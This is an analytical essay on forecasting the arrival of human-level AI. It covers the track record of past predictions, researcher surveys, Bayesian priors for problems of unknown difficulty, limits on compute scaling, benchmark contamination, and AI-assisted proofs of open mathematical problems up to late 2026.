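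Forecasters' dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about the predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this, since only 22% of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death. The second is that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. This had more support, as roughly a third of the predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern.

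Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, was a mistake. It had suggested that expertise was worthless. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether the forecast relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by profession.

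| Forecasters | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the samples are small. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because optimists choose that work. The database is also far from a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in an edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012.

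Armstrong and Sotala also give theoretical reasons for distrusting the dates, independent of the spreadsheet. Research on expertise finds that experts judge well when a task repeats itself and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI does it once or twice and may never learn the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, steady work whose duration people can estimate fairly well, from insight, whose timing they can't predict. Forecasts based on computing power treat AI as grind, usually without showing that it needs no new insight.

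Their example of an insight that nobody can schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then 153 years old. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines five forecasts and criticisms in detail, including the plans of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field. It concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgment.

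### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid one fault of the published forecasts by also reaching people who would not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists the early ones. The funder Coefficient Giving warns that most of these surveys drew either mainly on people who were not AI scientists or mainly on enthusiasts for human-level AI. Katja Grace and her collaborators began their larger surveys in 2016.

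| Year | Who answered | Central date for human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | 26 people in technology | 2085 | 80 |
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on the effects of AGI | 2050 | 39 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
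| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |

The definitions vary, so small differences between rows mean little. The central dates also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. The combined 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level machines within nine years and only a 50% chance within 45.

The 2016 survey also contained the experiment that Yudkowsky cited. The surveyors asked one group when machines would be able to do every task, and another when every occupation would be automated. The first group's estimate was 44 years and the second's was 121. Because the surveyors assigned the questions at random, the 77-year difference comes from the questions rather than from differences between the groups.

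Later surveys had the same result. According to Sarma and colleagues, the date for full automation in the 2022 survey was 2164, 104 years after the date for human-level machines. In 2023 the gap was still 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to put machines to work throughout the economy. But the 2016 question was about when such machines "could be built", so the time needed to put them to use should not have affected the answers. Some respondents may have answered about use anyway. Others may have pictured particular jobs, which makes the obstacles easier to imagine than the phrase "every task" does.

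Either way, the answers support Yudkowsky's conclusion that the respondents had no real estimate. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. It would be a mistake to treat 2047 as accurate to within a few years.

Changes over time are more informative, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so respondents were probably reacting to real progress, though perhaps also to the excitement about it. A change can also come from asking different people. To check for this, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed respondents from the 2016 survey three years later and compared individual answers from 49 of them.

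Some of the researchers' nearer forecasts can already be checked. In 2016 they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do it by the end of 2022. Early success on one task is only weak evidence of when AI will be able to do the last remaining task.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, though its respondents had not seen the reasoning models and agents of the past two years. By then, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s. Several methods have moved towards earlier dates, which is better evidence than a move in any one of them, but the methods are not independent, since everyone who uses them sees the same new AI systems.

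### How the two records support opposite conclusions

The way people collect past forecasts largely determines which kind of mistake they find. Ord's and Yudkowsky's cases are all inventions that now exist, which leaves out every technology that experts called remote and that is still remote. Forecasts of human-level AI have the opposite bias, because until it arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Simon's twenty-year forecast failed in 1980, but nobody can yet refute a 1960 forecast of 2300. For the same reason, all 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database were bound to be too early.

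The early failures are still evidence about the forecasters' assumptions. Suppose that human-level AI had the same chance of arriving in every year after the Dartmouth conference, with an average wait of twenty years. The chance that it wouldn't arrive in the 70 years to 2026 would be e^(−70/20), or about 3%. So the optimists almost certainly overestimated the chance per year in their own time. But we can infer little from this about the chance now, because developers have far more computing power, data and money, and AI that helps with the research.

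Past forecasts don't support a rule that hard problems are solved soon after experts call them hard. Lighthill was right in 1973 that general-purpose AI was remote, and more than fifty years later nobody has built it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but no commercial fusion power station exists today. A person who hears "it can't be done for fifty years" cannot tell from the speaker's confidence whether the forecast will prove wrong, as Wilbur Wright's did, or right, as Lighthill's did.

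This undermines the objection's third premise when that premise rests only on an expert's sense that human-level AI is very far off. It is equally reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date in the next few years. The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts have an advantage over Simon's because they come from an explicit model with interim predictions that others can check. But Simon's chess forecast was checkable too, and when a machine finally fulfilled it, that machine was still far from being able to do all the work a man can do. If the interim predictions come true, the model will be more credible, but its assumption about how much work remains after them will still be untested.

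## How to put a probability on a problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how hard it is to build human-level AI, but anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for it needs to know whether the chance of it being built in the next ten years is more like 1% or 50%. Forecasters can estimate that probability from very little information, but the result depends heavily on a few assumptions.

### A die with an unknown number of sides

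Suppose somebody rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 after a hundred failures and just before the roll that succeeds. The person rolling knows in advance that their last forecast will be far too long, but cannot improve it.

Research resembles this when success depends on an idea that could come at any time and failed attempts don't show how near it is. It doesn't when people can measure what remains, as tunnel builders can, or when researchers are working through a limited list of candidates. Someone looking for the one ace in a shuffled pile of 20 cards has a 5% chance of finding it with the first card, but a 50% chance with the 19th if the first 18 weren't aces.

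With human-level AI, though, nobody knows how many sides the die has, so a run of failures is evidence that it has many. A hundred rolls without a 1 would be almost impossible with a six-sided die, but would happen about 90% of the time with a thousand-sided one.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to reason about such a die when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession starts by treating every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

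By 2026, AI research had gone 70 years since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 without producing human-level AI. The chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance that the next ten years all fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

so the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) explains why this figure is too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Even somebody who knew nothing about AI would have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The 91% also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. It would be 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts. After 70 years that choice hardly matters (monthly attempts give 12.5%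 instead of 12.3%), but the initial overoptimism still inflates the estimate.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but nothing about what AI can do. To work out what such a person should believe, Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% with a lower chance of success in the first year, 1/N, based on how other ambitious projects have gone. In the simplest version, the chance of success within m more years, after n years of failure, is

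m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For the ten years after 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% |

Davidson preferred values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He considered four comparisons:

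- Scientific fields often achieve their great aims. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggested 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist.
- Several fields are trying to build technologies that would transform the world. If each had a high chance every year, such transformations would be far more common than they are, so the figure should be below 1/100.
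- Perhaps two past developments changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a figure below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year.

He thought all four arguments fairly weak, and a reasonable person could pick a number three times higher or lower.

Under the formula, seventy years of failure reduce an initial yearly chance of 1/2 to 1/72, but reduce one of 1/1000 only to 1/1070. Critics who cite those years therefore have a good reason not to be confident of success next year, but not a good reason to put the chance close to zero. Someone whose estimate for the next decade is below 1% must have thought, before the work began, that it would probably take a thousand years or so. Critics who argue from the record of failure that AI is too hard need to defend that earlier belief.

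Starting the count before 1956 lowers the estimate only slightly if earlier years are given less weight. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the count could start in 5000 BC, but a year in the Bronze Age contained far less technical progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 was worth only about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, was then about 3%, compared with 4% for a start in 1956. If all years since 5000 BC are weighted equally, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

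Counting effort instead of years changes the estimate more. Davidson first treated each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt, and then each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. A fast-growing field makes more of these attempts in a year. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. When he combined these approaches and gave some weight to AGI being impossible, he got 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% defensible.

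Computation has since grown faster than Davidson's cautious case assumed. In that case, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, with computation at a hundredth of its 2020 price, which implies about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which uses estimates by Epoch AI. In the cautious case, the field has therefore already made all the attempts it was due to make by 2036, without producing AGI. In the aggressive case, which assumes a $100 billion run, it has made a little over half of the attempts due between 2020 and 2036.

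One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's model, called the model useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Research doesn't consist of separate trials, but the model can be stated without them. A first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to even odds that the work would take more than 299 years, and people can have an opinion about that without assuming separate trials.

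A better objection is that the chance of success varies from year to year if several discoveries have to come in order. Davidson simulated this too. The chance was much lower than the simple model's in the early decades, but within a factor of two of it after about 50 years, provided that both models gave the same chance of success in the first century. They end up this close because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does. Someone who believes that five remain will get a lower figure, but needs evidence from outside the model for that belief.

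### A prior that treats every scale alike

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, starts from the amount of work a problem needs rather than the chance of success per attempt. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D and stays unsolved until people have spent D units of resources on it. He considers problems for which nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling a famous conjecture.

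For these he suggests a log-uniform prior, which gives each tenfold range of difficulty the same probability. D is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Such a prior needs a floor x and a ceiling y, because an endless series of equally likely ranges would add up to more than 100%. The chance of success before spending z units is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If people have already spent z units and failed, they know that D is greater than z, so z becomes the new floor. The chance that the next doubling of total effort succeeds is

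log 2 / log(y/z)

Suppose people have spent 1,000 units of effort and think the problem can't take more than a million. Three tenfold ranges remain, and a doubling covers 0.30 of one, so the chance that doubling the effort solves the problem is 0.30/3, or 10%. If the ceiling is 10,000, only one range remains and the chance is 30%. If it is 10^12, nine remain and the chance is about 3%. The original floor no longer affects the result, so the answer depends entirely on the ceiling, which is usually the number people know least about.

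A sharp ceiling also, oddly, makes the chance of success per doubling climb to certainty. With a ceiling of a million, the chance rises from 10% at 1,000 units to 100% at 500,000, since the problem must then be solved before the money doubles again. Cotton-Barratt offers the flat prior only as a rough approximation to a smoother curve, and it is least reliable near the edges. He gives two cases where it fails. If part of the job is long but predictable, D can't be less than that part. If people already know a slow, sure method, much of the probability should be at that method's cost.

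A Pareto distribution doesn't need a ceiling on difficulty. If z is the effort already spent without success, the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is α/z, where α measures how quickly the probability of great difficulty tails off. Each doubling of total effort therefore has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), which is 50% if α is 1 and about 10% if α is 0.15. This approach requires an estimate of α instead of the ceiling, and Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find the ceiling easier to estimate. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* doubted that there was any reason to expect difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution.

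All these priors give some chance that the problem will be solved tomorrow, even when everyone can see that it won't be. MIRI's *New Paper* reports that Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen dealt with this by using a Pareto distribution to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compared this to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off.

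### How long the effort can grow

Forecasting AGI by effort instead of years also requires forecasting the effort itself. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of these models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training computation, so there may be larger training runs than GPT-6 Astra's.

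Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four limits on such growth: electric power, chips, data and latency (the delay because each training step has to wait for the one before). Epoch AI judged a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030. That is about 210 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, and developers would reach it in mid-2030 if training compute grows 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, also found that present trends could continue until then. Epoch AI thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy.

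Building at a larger scale also causes delays. xAI's Colossus, which used about 300 megawatts, was the largest known AI supercomputer when Epoch AI wrote *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The next tenfold step needs more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI put the lead time for Meta's Hyperion site, which is over 1.5 gigawatts, at four to five years, although a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, was due to take only two. A major upgrade to a chip factory also takes about two years. When building takes this long, a company has to commit money to the next step before it knows whether the last one was worth the money.

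Chip production is already growing more slowly than training runs. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity must also slow towards 2.5-fold a year, because new chips soon make up most of the total. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which only a handful of companies make, so a memory shortage can delay chips that are otherwise ready.

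The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share will grow to about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's.

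Keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. This spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Seven doublings would take it past the output of the entire world. Epoch AI concludes that the growth can't last unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, but it does not expect progress to stop. Companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models with the computers they had.

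The strain may show earlier. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that AI companies must keep paying for new research cycles while also buying capacity to serve customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company can sell its computing time or use it for research, so high demand brings in money for new chips but makes each hour of research more expensive. Construction could also be a limit. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) warned in October that growth might soon hit a bottleneck.

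The supply of text is a separate limit. By a common rule of thumb, making the best use of 100 times the computation takes about ten times the data, and the amount of text people write doesn't grow tenfold every few years. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage on tasks where a computer can grade the model's attempts, because the model then produces its own training material.

Chip counts also understate growth in useful work. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better use of the same chips counts as effort in Cotton-Barratt's sense, and a shortage of power or money doesn't stop it.

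### If spending stops growing

In the example with 1,000 units spent and a ceiling of a million, suppose that spending has doubled every year, so that 500 of the 1,000 units were spent in the last year. If the doubling continues, total effort also doubles each year. The chance of success in each year, given no success before it, is 10% in the first year, 11% in the second and 13% in the third, and the chance of success within five years is 50%. If spending instead stays at 500 a year, the total goes from 1,000 to 1,500, then to 2,000 and 2,500. The yearly chances are then 5.9%, 4.4% and 3.6%, falling because each year adds a smaller fraction to the effort already made, and the five-year chance is only 18%.

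The same arithmetic works for training runs, with 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP as the amount already tried. The ceiling could be the 10^41 operations that Cotra's inputs give for the whole of evolution, though that is too low if evolution was very lucky. Someone who thinks present systems are close to human-level AI might choose 10^30. The last column assumes that spending stays level and that chips give 30% more computation per dollar each year, Epoch AI's estimate of their past improvement.

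| Ceiling, in FLOP | Chance of success by 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Chance in the next year if computation grows 4.3-fold | Chance in the next year if spending stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 77% | 21% | 3.8% |
| 10^35 | 29% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| 10^41 | 17% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

If spending stops growing, the yearly chance falls by more than four fifths, whatever the ceiling. So if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, the wait could become much longer. These figures count only the size of the largest run as effort. If better methods also count, the chances in the last column are too low.

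The table also makes the possibility hard to dismiss, because even the highest ceiling leaves about a one in six chance by 2030 if the growth continues. Getting that down to 1% would take a ceiling of around 10^260 FLOP, which amounts to assuming the problem is practically impossible.

### How much priors count in late 2026

Davidson's isolated person knows nothing about what AI can do, but other people have some evidence. Davidson accepted that a prior of this kind isn't worth forming when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. For example, nobody needs one for the release date of the next iPhone once Apple has announced it. Direct evidence seems to have mattered a good deal even in 2021, when Davidson's central estimate from such a prior was only 20% for AGI by 2100. At about the same time, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, gave a probability of about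 two thirds for transformative AI this century in *Forecasting transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes. The two milestones are defined differently, but that probably explains little of the gap.

The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above what the earlier trend had predicted. Measurements like this show how fast AI is improving, but they can't entirely replace a prior because the scale has no point marked "human-level AI".

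Bayes' rule combines a prior with such evidence by multiplying the prior odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose AI is ten times more likely to be as capable as it is now if human-level AI will arrive within ten years than if it will take longer. Laplace's 12% corresponds to odds of 10 to 71. Multiplying by ten gives 100 to 71, or 58%.

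| Prior for the next ten years | With a likelihood ratio of 10 | With a likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (Laplace) | 58% | 93% |
| 2.6% (first-year chance of 1/300) | 21% | 73% |
| 0.9% (first-year chance of 1/1000) | 9% | 48% |

The highest of these priors is 13 times the lowest. With a ratio of 100, the highest result is only about twice the lowest, but with a ratio of 10, people who agree about what the same AI systems show can still end up at 9% and 58%. Forecasters also have to avoid double counting, because much of the recent improvement in AI comes from larger training runs. If a prior already includes the growth of computation, new abilities should raise the probability by less.

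The right likelihood ratio is a matter of judgment. People who think that present methods will lead to human-level AI with more work should choose a high ratio, since they would expect to see systems like today's a few years before success. Those who think an essential ability is missing should choose a ratio close to 1, because AI could then write software and prove theorems just as well if success were forty years away.

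## Whether present AI lacks something that more of the same work cannot supply

People who think AI is missing an idea usually expect it to fail at particular tasks, and it has since attempted many of them. The results help test their view, which nobody can confirm by inspecting an AI system.

At a conference around the beginning of 2017, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was confident that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas.

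### Winograd schemas and dishes

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" is the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the schemas in 2010 as a better test of understanding than Turing's, because the right choice seems to take common sense. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that guesses gets about half of them right.

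In 2016 no program did much better than that, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that a new result of about 70% had already put the panellist's forecast in danger, but Kocijan and colleagues date the first system much better than chance to May 2019, when it scored 72.5%. By November another group had reached 90.1%. The two years covered by the forecast had ended around the start of 2019, so the forecast held, but by less than a year.

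The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for solving the schemas without making any progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus and two people who helped develop the test, conclude that he was right. Developers had tuned the successful systems on problems of the same kind, and success did not show that those systems had common sense. That may be true, but many people who had taken failure on the test as a sign that AI lacked common sense did not take success as a sign that it had acquired any.

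The dishwasher forecast held for much longer, but a robot has now put the dishes away. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of what robots could do in February 2026, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged that the company Figure had the most complete demonstration. Its humanoid robot loads and unloads the dishes, adds detergent and starts the wash, about 40% more slowly than a person. It handles only larger items, not cutlery, and Figure has not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. In a four-minute film, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without help, but The Decoder notes in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* that there are no data on error rates.

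Both panellists were right that neither feat would be achieved within two years. But the schemas took less than three years and the dishes about nine, and the panellists' answers gave no indication of which would come first. Experts can sometimes tell that a feat is not yet possible without being able to tell how long it will take.

### Other feats on the list

Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles he published in 2019, to measure how efficiently a system learns. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Knowing many facts hardly helps, and for four years larger language models scored little better than smaller ones. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

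Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The leading models of the time scored in single digits, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% eleven months later. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by trying things. Its scoring compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

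AI has also achieved some feats sooner than forecasts suggested. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top professional. Forecasting also tests judgment, and AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

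| Feat | Who named it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Simon, 1957: within ten years | Deep Blue did it in May 1997 |
| Beating a top professional at Go | Coulom, 2014: perhaps ten more years | AlphaGo did it in March 2016 |
| 90% on Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2010, as a test of understanding; a panellist, about 2017 | November 2019 |
| Putting away the dishes | A panellist, about 2017 | On film by early 2026, with no error rate |
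| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance by 2025 | July 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, 2019 | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Chollet and colleagues, March 2025 | 84.6% in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Chollet and colleagues, March 2026 | Below 1% at its launch |
| Forecasting as well as skilled people | Metaculus, in contests since 2024 | First and second place in September 2026 |
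| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Armstrong and Sotala, 2012, as an insight nobody can schedule | November 2026 |
| Settling the invariant subspace problem | Mathematicians, for decades | December 2026 |

A list like this favours feats that AI has since achieved, because those are the ones people remember. Rivière and Denain give examples of feats it has not achieved. As of February 2026, robots had shown only fragments of the skills needed to assemble IKEA furniture or cook a simple meal.

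### What a success shows

When AI achieves one of these feats, either AI has become more general or, as with chess, the feat needed less intelligence than people thought. Suppose that in 1990 somebody thought it 70% likely that champion-level chess took general intelligence. If it did, they gave a machine a 1% chance of winning by 1997, and if it didn't, a 30% chance. After Deep Blue's victory, the probability that chess takes general intelligence should fall to

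(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 7%

The victory should therefore have changed this person's opinion of chess a great deal, but their opinion of machines much less. Yudkowsky read AlphaGo differently because its designers had applied fairly general learning methods to Go. He took it as a sign that those methods would achieve more than he had expected.

One way to tell the two readings apart is to see what else the system can do. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the systems that solved the Winograd schemas in 2019 could do little besides language exercises. A leading model of 2026 resolves pronouns, writes software, holds a conversation and proves theorems with the same weights. If each of six unrelated tasks had an even chance of allowing a shortcut, the chance that all six did would be under 2%.

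The tasks are related, though, in that a computer can quickly mark most of them. A sceptic could therefore explain most of the table by saying that AI masters whatever a machine can mark. Forecasting fits this explanation less well, since the answer may take months to arrive, although developers can practise on past events. Better evidence would come from tasks in fields where marking is slow, chosen by somebody other than the developers after the model was finished. Results on such work are still poor, as METR found with the evaluations that models designed for its staff.

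### Contaminated benchmarks

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and can really answer a share a of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c) × a

Models train on much of the public internet, so any public test can leak into their training data, either directly or through web pages that discuss it. A model that can solve half of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to 40% of the rest will score 70%.

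Landgrebe and Smith describe a study in which researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess its text, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method that consistently detects such contamination.

The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem test of fixing software faults. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. The staff also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

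Flawed problems lower scores and leaked answers raise them. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. If those can be passed only by a model that has seen the answers, any other model could score at most 84%. The best reported scores were near 80%, where it is hard to tell nearly perfect skill from good memory. The 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI's staff examined only problems that were hard for the model.

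Scores can mislead even without a leak. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The study found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average. AI systems that mark other systems' answers also tend to favour long ones, correct or not.

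Tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Landgrebe and Smith explain this by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They are right that a high score on an old public test is weak evidence of general ability, but showing that the ability is absent requires evidence of failures on new problems.

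### Proofs of open problems

In 2026 AI solved problems whose answers nobody had.

- On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the question as both simple to explain and mathematically deep.
- In July Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, calls it a century-old problem.
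- On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, this resolved one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open.
- On 20 November Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.
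- On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers confirmed four things within a day: the formal statement, which specialists had vetted, is the Riemann hypothesis; the whole proof compiles; two independent tools agree that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement; and several proof checkers, some by different people in different programming languages, accept it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that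 his own check of all 175,187 files found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Contamination cannot explain a result like this, because there was no existing answer to include in the training data, and neither can a badly written test, because the statement was public and experts had agreed on it. A proof checker also does not accept an answer for being long or confident. The remaining danger is that a machine proves an easier statement that resembles the famous one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checked Anthropic's December result for this problem. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, called Banach spaces, so the audit expanded every definition to see which spaces the theorem covered. It confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, as the open problem does,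 and three proof checkers accepted the proof.

These results do not measure how often AI succeeds, because companies mostly announce the problems they solve, while a benchmark also counts failures. One failure is on record from August, when Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to settle the Riemann hypothesis and had proved a related result instead. Three months later Claude had helped to find the full proof, so the failure was a poor guide to how long the problem would remain unsolved. People also chose the problems, and Alpöge guided much of the approach to the Riemann hypothesis.

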